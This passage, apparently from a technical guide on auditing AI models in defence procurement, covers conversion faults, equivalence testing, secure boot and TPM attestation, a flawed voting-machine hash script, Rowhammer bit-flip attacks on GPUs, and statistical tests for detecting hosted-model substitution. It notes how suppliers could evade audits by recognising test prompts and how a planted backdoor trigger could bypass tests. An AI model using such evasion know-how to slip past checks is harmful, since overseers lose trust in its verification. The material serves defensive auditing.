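A converted model can exactly match a re-derivation from the original weights and still not work. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched, so the fault in those five came from the conversion recipe.

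The conversion recipe had left out the importance matrix. For a coding model with three billion weights, adding one raised the number of tasks solved from zero to between 76 and 113 at three of the four precision levels that had failed, while the fourth stayed weak. A smaller model from the same family still worked after conversion without the matrix, so an auditor cannot judge a recipe by its success on another model. Patodiya found that a screen of 15 tasks, taking about 30 seconds per file, caught all seven failures.

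A quick screen of this kind catches a broken model, but both it and a comparison of average scores can miss a slightly worse one. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two models had exactly the same score in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 the compressed model got different questions right. Likewise, a detector could find 80 of 100 vehicles both before and after conversion but miss a different 20 afterward, perhaps all of one type.

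The contract should therefore say in advance how large a difference in accuracy is acceptable. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited did so. The margin also determines how many test questions the contractor needs:

*n ≈ 6.18 × d / m²*

Here *m* is the margin and *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. The formula gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the models are equally accurate, with at most a 5% risk of confirming it wrongly. At the median *d* in Singh's collection, 0.12, a margin of two percentage points requires about 1,850 questions. A margin of one point requires four times as many.

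Aviation engineers have proposed a way to reuse some of the original test evidence. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, treat the gap between a model's measured error and its permitted error as a budget for the conversion. Suppose a model estimates the distance to a runway, the limit on its error is 5 metres, and its worst error in testing was 4.2 metres. If the converted copy never differs from the original by more than 0.8 metres on the same inputs, it must also stay within the limit on them:

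*error of the copy ≤ error of the original + difference between the two*

The contractor still has to run the copy on the test inputs, preferably on the target hardware, but does not have to repeat every analysis, because Valot and colleagues give similar formulas for other measures of accuracy. If the original had no margin left, the copy would have to match it exactly.

The functional test should use the same software, settings and templates as the fielded system. Patodiya found two community files that solved only 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks because they lacked the template that wraps the user's text. With the right template, the same weights solved 98 and 101. If repeating the conversion reproduces the file exactly but the model still fails its test, the auditor should check the settings and the conversion recipe first, since downloading the file again will not help.

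## Checking the model on the device that runs it

Suppose the contractor has tested and signed one engine file for the detector and installed it on 500 aircraft. An auditor checking whether a particular aircraft still runs that file has to rely partly on the aircraft's computer. An intruder who controls that computer can make it report the approved digest while it runs a different model. Engineers therefore start the check from a small component that is hard to alter. Each program then checks or records the next before starting it, up to the model.

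### Secure boot

A computer starts by running firmware stored on the circuit board, then drivers, then a bootloader, and finally the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Secure boot blocks any unapproved program in this sequence. The NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the version on most PCs and servers. The firmware first compares each program with a deny list of revoked certificates and digests. If nothing matches, the firmware checks an allow list and runs the program only if it finds a match there. The bootloader usually checks the kernel against the same lists.

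Whoever can change the lists decides what the computer will run. Changes must be signed with a "key exchange key" or with the platform key, which also controls the key exchange keys. On a typical computer, the manufacturer holds the platform key and Microsoft holds a key exchange key, so the operator has to trust both companies. An operator can install its own keys and approve fewer programs, but then has to maintain the lists. Many embedded boards use a simpler scheme, in which the equipment maker permanently burns the digest of its public key into the processor.

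Secure boot can be switched on and still give no protection. In the PKFail case, manufacturers shipped devices with test keys, some of which had leaked, so attackers could bypass the checks. The BlackLotus malware used a flaw in the Windows bootloader to disable enforcement while the computer still showed secure boot as active. Some firmware skips checks to start faster. An auditor should inspect the installed keys and the checking mode as well as the on/off setting.

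### Measurement into a security chip

Secure boot has no way of proving to an outsider which programs ran. That is the job of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip or a protected part of the main processor. The Department of Defense has told its components since 2014 to buy computers that have one. Before each program starts, the program already running hashes it and sends the digest to the TPM, which updates a register:

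*new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the next program)*

Software can add digests to the boot registers but cannot set the registers to a chosen value, and only a restart clears them. The firmware records the bootloader's digest before the bootloader starts, so a malicious bootloader cannot remove its own digest.

The NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) stresses that a TPM observes but does not enforce, so a computer with a malicious bootloader will start normally unless another program reads the TPM's registers and acts on them. The operator also has to trust the maker of the TPM and the maker of the first piece of firmware, which nothing measures. If the TPM is a separate chip, someone with the right probes can tap its exposed wiring.

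### Hashing the model at load

These boot checks normally end with the operating system. The detector's engine is an ordinary data file, so secure boot would not detect a change to it. The program that loads the model therefore has to verify the signature on the manifest, hash each listed file (including the configuration file), and refuse to continue if a digest differs from the one in the manifest.

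The loader should also send the digests to the TPM, so that one record covers the software and the model. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can do this by hashing selected files when a program opens them and adding the results to a TPM register. At this step the operator is trusting the people who wrote the loader and the operating system. A doctored loader could record the approved digest and load something else, so the record has to include the loader's digest, taken before it starts.

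### The signed report

Sending this record to someone else for checking is called remote attestation. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* divides the work among three parties. An attester, here the aircraft's computer, produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence. A relying party, perhaps the maintenance officer who clears the aircraft to fly, bases a decision on the result.

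The verifier sends the computer a random number. The TPM signs this number together with its register values, using a key that never leaves the chip, and the computer adds a log of the individual digests. The verifier checks the signature and recomputes the register values from the log. If someone has edited the log, the recomputed values won't match the signed ones. The random number prevents a computer that has been tampered with from sending a report signed before the tampering.

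The verifier also needs a record of which key belongs to which aircraft. Otherwise a tampered aircraft could pass the random number to a clean one and return the clean one's report. The operator has to trust whoever runs the verifier and the TPM's manufacturer, whose certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. If the aircraft has no data link, a maintenance laptop can act as the verifier, but the laptop then needs protecting too.

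### Comparison with the baseline

The verifier must compare its list of digests with approved values. The manifest supplies these for the model, but the values for firmware and the operating system have to come from their vendors, which can publish them in a signed file called a reference integrity manifest. In November 2024 the NSA found that few vendors did so, and that no commercial product combined device identity, signed reports and approved values to provide continuous monitoring. A buyer should require the contractor to supply the full list of approved values and update it with every software release, because even a routine firmware update changes the registers.

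Without such a list, administrators may record the digests of a new unit and treat them as approved. Later checks can then detect changes made since installation, but they will miss any earlier error or substitution. Whoever maintains the approved values can also make any model pass, so a second person should review each change.

### A hash check that passed without comparing anything

Even a correct list of trusted hashes is useless if the comparison doesn't take place. Election Systems & Software (ES&S), a voting-machine manufacturer, supplied scripts that officials could use to check that their equipment ran the certified software. Texas examined a new version of the company's system in August 2020. Mechler (2020) reports in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0* that he forgot to copy the file of trusted hashes to the USB drive during the examination. The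 script printed an error about the missing file and then a message that the firmware matched.

The script compared two lists of hashes with a standard program, diff, and reported a match if diff's normal output was empty. When one list was missing, diff sent its error message to a separate output that the script ignored, so the script reported a match. Checking diff's status code would have revealed the problem, because diff returns 0 for identical files, 1 for different ones and 2 for an error. The scripts for the company's other scanners and voting devices had the same fault.

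Mechler found two further weaknesses. He learned that ES&S staff had sometimes run the hash check for customers, which he called a conflict of interest at best. The procedure for the election management computers compared their hashes with "golden" hashes taken just after installation, so it could not show that the computers held the certified version. He still recommended certification, on the understanding that counties would run the check themselves with two people present, but said he would not recommend future releases without substantial improvements. Another examiner, Sneeringer (2020), noted in *Voting System Examination* that the state had obtained the files directly from the test laboratory, which preserved the chain of custody. His report does not mention the script. Neither examiner reported any altered software.

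*Voting's Hash Problem*, published by the journalism site Zero Day, later described real mismatches that ES&S had told counties to ignore. The company said that a small image file with an old copyright date caused them, and that such a result was "considered a match". The test laboratories agreed that the file was harmless, but an insider would then know which file officials overlook. Approving the digest of each known version of the image would be safer, because any other version would still fail. ES&S disputed part of the account, saying that its standard procedure had always been for counties to run the hash check.

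An auditor can guard against this kind of fault by testing the checker first. The check should fail if the manifest is missing, a listed file is missing, or one bit of a file has changed.

### The gap between checking and use

A load-time check verifies the model only when it loads, and the aircraft may then fly for hours. The loader has to load the same bytes it hashed, or an intruder can swap the file between hashing and loading. After loading, a fault or an attack can change the weights in the processor's memory while the file on disk stays correct.

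The device can hash the weights in memory at intervals, for example with Sentry, the system for hashing models on a GPU. The baseline then needs a digest of the weights as laid out in memory, because loading software often rearranges them. If the check runs every ten minutes, an altered weight will be in use for five minutes on average before the next check. At 30 pictures a second, the detector would process 9,000 pictures in that time.

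The check can't cover the KV cache, the intermediate results that a language model keeps in memory from text it has already processed and reuses for each new word. The cache changes constantly, so there can be no approved digest to compare it with. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that bit flips can corrupt the cache too.

### How often memory changes, and what it does to a model

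Memory errors occur naturally, such as when a particle from space strikes a chip. Many GPUs have error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 855 days of records from a university system with 1,168 GPUs. The average time between memory errors was more than 30 times as long as for the GPUs' other hardware, not counting single-bit errors, because ECC repaired those automatically. One memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset. A device without ECC would not repair single-bit errors this way, and one at high altitude would receive far more radiation.

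In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested three language models on 13 sets of tasks, flipping one bit per trial in either a weight or an intermediate result. Averaged over the models, the largest loss of accuracy was 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks, from faults in intermediate results, and 5.01 points on tasks that require a longer answer, such as writing a program. Flipped bits in weights lowered multiple-choice accuracy by at most about 1.9 points, but they did more damage in long answers because the model uses the wrong weight again for every word. In a deployed model, the wrong weight would remain until someone reloaded the file.

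Those are averages over randomly chosen bits, and flipping the worst bits does far more harm. An attacker can also cause flips deliberately with Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, with ECC off. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a weight, the kind that turned 0.5 into 32,768 in the earlier example, cut the accuracy of five image models by 56% to 80%.

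The attack has since become much stronger. *GPUThor* (2026) reports between 18,000 and 94,000 different flips on each of four workstation GPU models, compared with 19 to 658 for the 2025 method on the same models. With that many flips, several can fall in the same group of bits, which is more than ECC can repair. In separate 2026 tests, researchers found most of 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory vulnerable but could not flip bits on cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

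NVIDIA recommends enabling ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that the company's 2025 advice also covered Jetson, its line of embedded computers. ECC is commonly off by default on GPUs with GDDR memory, partly because it takes up memory and slows the processor. The baseline should therefore record the ECC setting, and the device should report it along with the digests. *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a notice from OSG, a network of shared research computers, passes on NVIDIA's current advice that ECC is not a complete defence and that operators should also monitor memory errors.

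A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the GPU. That is easy on a server shared by strangers and much harder on an aircraft that runs only approved software, so natural faults are probably the more common problem in the field. A quick safeguard is to run the detector on a few stored photographs before each flight and compare the scores with those from the original tests.

### Attestation by the processor and the GPU

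A trusted execution environment (TEE) narrows the gap after loading by shielding the model from the operating system. For a model on a GPU, the TEE on the main processor attests to the software that loads the model, and the GPU signs a separate report of its firmware and settings. Once a verifier has accepted both, the software can send the weights to the GPU over an encrypted connection. The operator has to trust the makers of both chips, and TEEs do not prevent memory faults. GPU support for TEEs is mostly limited to data-centre products, so the detector's embedded computer would probably have to rely on secure boot and a TPM.

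In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells TEE-based services, published the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard that makes attestation a condition for opening a model. Its main purpose is to protect a developer's secret weights on a customer's computers, but it also prevents the model from running on unapproved software. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a policy that lists the permitted software and hardware evidence. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the steps:

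1. The customer's software asks a key service for the decryption key and receives a single-use challenge.
2. The processor, and the GPU if the policy requires it, sign evidence tied to that challenge and to a temporary encryption key.
3. The key service checks the signatures, certificates, revocation lists and software digests against the policy.
4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key so that only the software that supplied the evidence can read it.

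According to OPAQUE, the exchange has worked on real hardware, including an NVIDIA H100 GPU and cloud servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the key service and the customer's software in a single ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests that come with the standard also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but a buyer would have to repeat the exchange on the intended hardware.

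In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's platform chief, Imran Siddique, describes a service that released a placeholder key for an approved software digest and refused it for a changed one. He cautions that an approved digest doesn't make the software safe, because a function that exports the weights will still work if it is part of the approved program.

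The standard also requires the software to renew its permission regularly, and to stop and erase the key if permission lapses. This suits a data centre better than an aircraft. If a unit may be out of contact for two weeks, the renewal period has to be longer than that, and someone who steals the unit could use the model for that whole period.

Researchers with physical access to current hardware have defeated its attestation. This matters for captured equipment because a verifier cannot tell a signature made with an extracted key from a genuine one. The operator should revoke the keys of any missing aircraft and, if it is recovered, inspect it by hand before trusting its reports again.

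### Checking 500 aircraft

Auditors who inspect units by hand usually have time for only a sample. Suppose someone has altered the detector on 10 of the 500 aircraft, and the auditors pick 50 at random. The chance that all 10 altered aircraft fall outside the sample is

*(450/500) × (449/499) × … × (441/491) ≈ 0.345*

The sample therefore has about a 65% chance of including at least one altered aircraft. The auditors would have to inspect 129 aircraft to raise that chance to 95%. If the intruder altered only one, a sample of 50 would have a 10% chance of including it.

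Automated hashing can cover all 500 aircraft. Each one hashes its own files, so checking the whole fleet takes no longer than checking the slowest aircraft, and the verifier receives only a short report from each. The operator should treat any aircraft that sends no report as unchecked, because an intruder could disable the reporting instead of forging it.

Manual inspection is still useful for checking the reports. An auditor can remove the storage from a few aircraft, hash the files on a separate computer and compare the results with what each aircraft reported. A difference would mean that the reporting software is faulty or compromised, and the operator could no longer rely on reports from other aircraft with the same software.

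## Checking a model that the customer cannot hold

An operator can hash the detector's files because they are on its own aircraft. Many customers use a hosted model, which the supplier runs on computers it controls. The customer sends inputs and receives outputs but has no model file to hash.

The US military now uses hosted models on a large scale. GenAI.mil, the Department of War's portal for generative AI, had almost 1.7 million users at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August, the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to the portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI's product went through months of security testing before the department approved it for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its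 own ChatGPT today*). Test results like these apply only while the service runs the same model.

A supplier can change a hosted model without telling anyone, for example by switching to a quantized copy to save money or sending some requests to a smaller model when demand is high. It can also make a mistake. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recall that faults in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them. At the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

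For a physical configuration audit (PCA), an auditor could visit the supplier's data centre and hash the weights file there. That would confirm that the supplier has the approved model, but not that the supplier uses it to answer the customer's requests.

### A published digest and attested hardware

The closest substitute for hashing the file requires the supplier's help. Before the functional tests, the supplier publishes a digest of the weights. It then runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which attests to the software and weights loaded in it. The customer's program compares the attested digest with the published one. It sends its requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, so the supplier can't secretly redirect those requests to another model.

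In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a trusted execution environment (TEE) slows a language model with eight billion weights on one H100 GPU. The TEE reduced the number of words produced per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. A large model spread over many GPUs might slow down more, as happens in training.

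The result is a yes or no, as with a file, provided the customer trusts the chip makers. But the supplier has to publish the digests and, as Cai and colleagues point out, use open-source serving software so that outsiders can work out what the attested measurements refer to. Otherwise, the customer can check only the model's answers.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

The answers are most useful when the customer can get a trusted copy of the model. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies sell access to hosted versions. But a customer can't just compare the two copies' replies to the same question, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even one copy can answer it differently each time.

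Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. Let *P* be the reference copy's distribution of answers to a set of prompts, and *Q* the hosted model's. The hypotheses are:

*H₀: P = Q*  and  *H₁: P ≠ Q*

In their main simulations, they used 25 prompts and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each model, which makes 250 answers on each side. Each answer was at most 50 tokens (pieces of text) long. Their statistic is a form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions:

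*distance = agreement within P + agreement within Q − 2 × agreement between P and Q*

Here "agreement" depends on how many positions have the same token in two answers to the same prompt. Suppose that, on average, two answers from the reference copy match at 40% of positions, two answers from the hosted model match at 44%, and pairs with one answer from each match at 40%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.04. If the models were identical, all three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the distance would be close to zero.

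To find out how large a distance chance alone can produce, the customer draws both sets of answers from the reference copy, computes the distance, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 3 of those distances are at least as large as the one observed, the p-value is 0.003. The customer rejects *H₀* when the p-value falls below a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.05. That limit is also the rate at which the test wrongly flags an honest supplier.

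At the 0.05 limit, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a change, was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 hosted Llama models from nine companies, with a stricter limit of 0.01. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 models (35%) differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test could not identify the cause, which might have been quantization, a different setting or a bug. The services have had more than two years to change, so the 35% figure is mainly of historical interest.

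### How the number of queries grows

A customer needs more answers to detect a substitute that behaves more like the original. Suppose the customer repeatedly asks for a random digit. Language models have favourite digits, and the approved model answers "7" 30% of the time. A cheaper model chooses "7" more often, by a difference *d*. For an 80% chance of detecting the switch, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of queries is roughly:

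*n ≈ 6.18 × 0.3 × 0.7 / d²*

| Cheaper model answers "7" | Difference | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 20 points | 32 |
| 40% | 10 points | 130 |
| 35% | 5 points | 520 |
| 31% | 1 point | 13,000 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of queries needed. If the two models answered "7" equally often, no number of queries would reveal the switch, and the customer would need a different question. Comparing digests, by contrast, reveals a single changed bit as easily as a completely different model.

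The supplier can also shrink the difference by diverting only some requests. If it sends 10% of them to the model that answers "7" half the time, the overall share of sevens rises from 30% to 32%. The customer then needs about 3,200 queries instead of 32.

As the share of diverted requests falls, the number of queries needed grows more slowly if the cheaper model sometimes gives an answer that the approved one almost never gives. Suppose half of the cheaper model's answers are like this. With 10% of requests diverted, each query has a 5% chance of exposing the switch, so the customer needs 59 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. With 5% diverted, the customer needs 119, about twice as many.

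*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports this slower growth for many pairs of commercial models. Its method, IRIS, prompts a service for random numbers or strings and compares the replies with those of known models. It typically needed about 8 queries to distinguish an honest service from one that diverted 40% of requests, 16 for 20%, 32 for 10% and 64 for 5%.

### Error rates in the newer tests

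Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS more fully by mixing real answers from two models to simulate services that diverted 30% of requests. With 80 queries per service, they detected the diversion in 85% of cases on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. The detection rate excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs they tried, in which the models were too alike or the approved model's answers were not distinctive enough.

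Unlike a digest comparison, a test with these error rates can only change the probability that a supplier is diverting requests. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a supplier diverts 30% of requests. If IRIS flags the service, that probability rises to about 72%, and if not, it falls to about 0.8%. An auditor who ran the test daily would wrongly flag an honest supplier about six times a year, so a flag should lead to a second, larger test before anyone records a discrepancy.

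Quantized copies of a model are harder to detect than different models. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish original models from 8-bit copies, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They also ran the MMD test on a 70-billion-weight model, and when the supplier sent only 20% of requests to an 8-bit copy, the test flagged the service no more often than it would flag an honest one.

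*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, in which the auditor sends each of 100 prompts once to the hosted model and 100 times to a reference copy. For each prompt, the auditor scores every answer by how unlikely its words are under the reference copy, then ranks the hosted model's answer among the other 100. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Too many ranks near one end suggest a different model.

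They averaged the detection rate over every share of diverted requests, from none to all. The rank test averaged 39% for a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma model, compared with 21% for the MMD test. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test averaged only about 5%, which is the false-alarm rate it was set to allow, and no other method they tried was reliable either.

The rank test has an advantage against a dishonest supplier, because its prompts look like ordinary traffic. A supplier that recognises a test can send its requests to the approved model and everything else to the cheaper one. Repeated requests for random digits would be fairly easy to recognise.

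Harmless differences can also cause alarms. Zhu and colleagues found that one hosted version of Mistral left out the space at the start of each answer. The MMD test flagged that version every time, but only 21% of the time after they restored the space. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of companies hosting the same model, because of differences in quantization and GPU software. An auditor must therefore decide in advance which differences are acceptable.

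Some unofficial resellers substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked 24 model services from such sellers and reports that 11 failed an identity test and another 3 deviated substantially. Some services sold as GPT-5 behaved more like GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. These results are weak evidence about a supplier under a military contract, but they are a good reason to avoid buying through an intermediary.

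### Comparing a closed model with its own past

If a supplier keeps its model's weights secret, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT, the customer has no trusted copy. The customer can still check whether the service has changed since an earlier date. Chauvin and colleagues do this with prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the reply. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's choices, to its minimum. Most prompts then produce the same first word every time, but a tied prompt sometimes produces one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so that one word appears every time.

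They use five such prompts and ask each one three times. If the model is unchanged and each tie is even, it returns the same word all three times for a given prompt with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

In controlled tests, the method scored a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time (an AUC of 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing). The best of the other methods that used only the answers reached 0.61 at the same cost. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. One supplier, Together AI, confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per service per year.

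This method cannot show that the service was running the right model at the start. The customer should therefore record the first answers during the functional configuration audit (FCA), so that any later change is a warning that the test evidence may no longer apply. The customer also needs tied prompts, and a search of 131 services found them for at most 78%. Two services could not be checked because they hid the first words of the model's reasoning.

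### Recomputing a sample of the answers

Someone who holds the weights can check individual answers by repeating the computation, but rounding can change the result here too. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can alter the order of additions and therefore the rounding. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls this the most common source of numerical noise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even with random sampling switched off.

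Karvonen and colleagues allow for this noise. At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the highest. If the supplier discloses the seed that generated the random numbers, a verifier can add the same ones and predict the token. When the supplier is honest, more than 98% of the predictions match the supplier's output.

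The verifier then measures the gap between the scores wherever the tokens differ. Suppose the supplier's answer has "river" where the verifier expected "bridge". If the verifier's scores for the two words are 5.01 and 5.02, rounding could easily explain the difference, but if they are 3.5 and 5.02, it probably could not. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set using honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

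With about 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999). Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, the method could not reliably detect a small change in temperature when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. It could when the verifier used the supplier's hardware and software.

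Recomputing an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the verifier can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once instead of one by one. But the customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights. The contract could require the supplier to give them to an independent laboratory, which would recompute a random sample of the customer's logged answers. The laboratory should choose the sample after the supplier has answered, so that the supplier can't treat those requests differently.

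Software that always does the arithmetic in the same order would make the check stricter. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at normal speed, checks it with a fixed-order calculation and rolls back the text whenever the two disagree. This checking can be limited to requests that need repeatable answers, such as those for an audit. If the laboratory used the same software and type of GPU, it could treat any difference in output as a discrepancy.

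A supplier could also provide a cryptographic proof that it ran the model correctly, which a customer can check without seeing the weights. The check would again give a yes or no, but producing the proof is far too slow for normal use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with seven billion weights.

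## What a matching hash does and does not show about behaviour

Customers check a model's identity so that they can rely on tests of another copy. The contractor tests the detector once, installs the same files on 500 aircraft and expects the results to hold for all of them. That expectation depends on four premises:

1. Tests showed how one copy of the model behaves.
2. The fielded copy has the same bytes.
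3. The aircraft's computer runs those bytes in the same way as the test computer did.
4. The fielded copy meets conditions similar to those in the tests.

If all four are true, the test results describe the fielded model as well as they describe the tested one. A matching digest supports only the premise about bytes, and the other three need different evidence:

| Premise | Evidence for it | What can still go wrong |
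|---|---|---|
| Tests showed how one copy behaves | Records from the functional configuration audit (FCA) | The model has a fault that no test provoked |
| Same bytes | Digests, signatures, hashing at load, remote attestation | A weight changes in memory after loading |
| Same execution | Digests of the settings, code and libraries; stored photographs with known scores | An operator moves a slider, or a different chip rounds differently |
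| Similar conditions | Comparison of images from service with the test images | The weather, the camera or an opponent's tactics change |

A physical configuration audit (PCA) doesn't support the premise about conditions, because it examines only the item. The detector has the same digest over a desert as over a snowfield. A training record doesn't directly support any of the four premises, but it can help the contractor choose tests. If the training photographs include no snow, for example, the contractor should test the detector in snow.

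Known failures also carry over from one copy to another. If a crew reports that the detector missed a truck under a camouflage net, engineers can run the same picture through another copy with the same files and settings and expect the same miss. A fault in one pump, by contrast, may come from a flaw in that pump alone.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure establish

Suppose the detector makes no serious error on 3,000 test photographs, chosen at random from the kind it will see in service. Its true failure rate *p* may still be above zero. The chance of 3,000 successes in a row is

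*(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰*

If *p* is 0.1%, this comes to just under 5%. A detector with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to have no failures, so the contractor can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

If a copy's digest matches and the other premises hold, this limit applies to that copy too. The contractor doesn't need to run 3,000 trials on each aircraft, and comparing digests adds practically no uncertainty.

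The 0.1% limit on the failure rate may be too high. The detector processes 30 pictures a second, or 108,000 an hour, so that rate would mean 108 failures an hour on each aircraft. To support a limit of one failure an hour, the contractor would need about 324,000 trials without a failure. Successive pictures from one flight would not count as separate trials, because they look almost the same.

Suppose the detector has a fault that only one picture in a billion triggers. The 3,000 tests have about a 3 in a million chance of including such a picture, and the contractor would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance. The fault is in the weights, so every copy with the approved digest has it. When all 500 aircraft are flying, they process 54 million pictures an hour, so one aircraft would encounter the trigger about every 18.5 hours.

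That calculation assumes triggers turn up by chance. Someone who has planted a backdoor can supply the trigger on purpose, for instance by painting a yellow square on the roof of every truck in a convoy. The detector might then mislabel the whole convoy. The 0.1% limit would still be correct for photographs like those in the tests, but the crew could not rely on it for this convoy.

Ordinary weather can also undermine the limit. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test photographs showed snow and the model failed on none of them. Its failure rate in snow could still be as high as 9.5%. If half the photographs in a winter deployment show snow, the overall failure rate could be nearly 5% and still be consistent with the test results.

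### The same function with a different digest

Two files can also have different digests and behave identically. Take a network with two inputs, one output and two hidden units, which are intermediate results between the inputs and the output. The function *relu* replaces any negative value with zero:

*h₁ = relu(3x₁ − x₂)*

*h₂ = relu(x₁ + 4x₂)*

*y = 2h₁ + 5h₂*

The weights file contains 3, −1, 1, 4, 2, 5. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the hidden units are 1 and 9, and the output is 2 × 1 + 5 × 9 = 47.

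An engineer now swaps the two hidden units, so the file contains 1, 4, 3, −1, 5, 2. The hidden units give 9 and 1, and the output is 5 × 9 + 2 × 1 = 47. The two files give the same output for every input, because the swap only changes the order of the terms in the sum. But the digest is different, because every number in the file has moved.

A layer with 4,096 hidden units has 4,096! possible orders, a number with 13,020 digits. The layer computes the same function in every order, apart from small rounding differences from adding terms in a different order. The engineer could also change the weights without changing the function by doubling the weights going into a hidden unit and halving the weight coming out of it. For example, incoming weights of 3 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 2 would become 6, −2 and 1.

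A mismatch means that the auditor can no longer assume that the test results apply, although the model may still behave the same way. If the contractor has reordered the units and kept a record of the new order, the auditor can reverse the change and compare the digests again. Without such a record, the contractor should repeat the tests, because finding out whether two large networks compute the same function is usually much harder than testing one of them again.

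### The same weights with different outputs

Identical weights can also give different outputs, because rounding depends on the chip, the software and the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how this happens and reports an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers. The prompt asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights about the physicist Richard Feynman. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers diverged further from there. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26.

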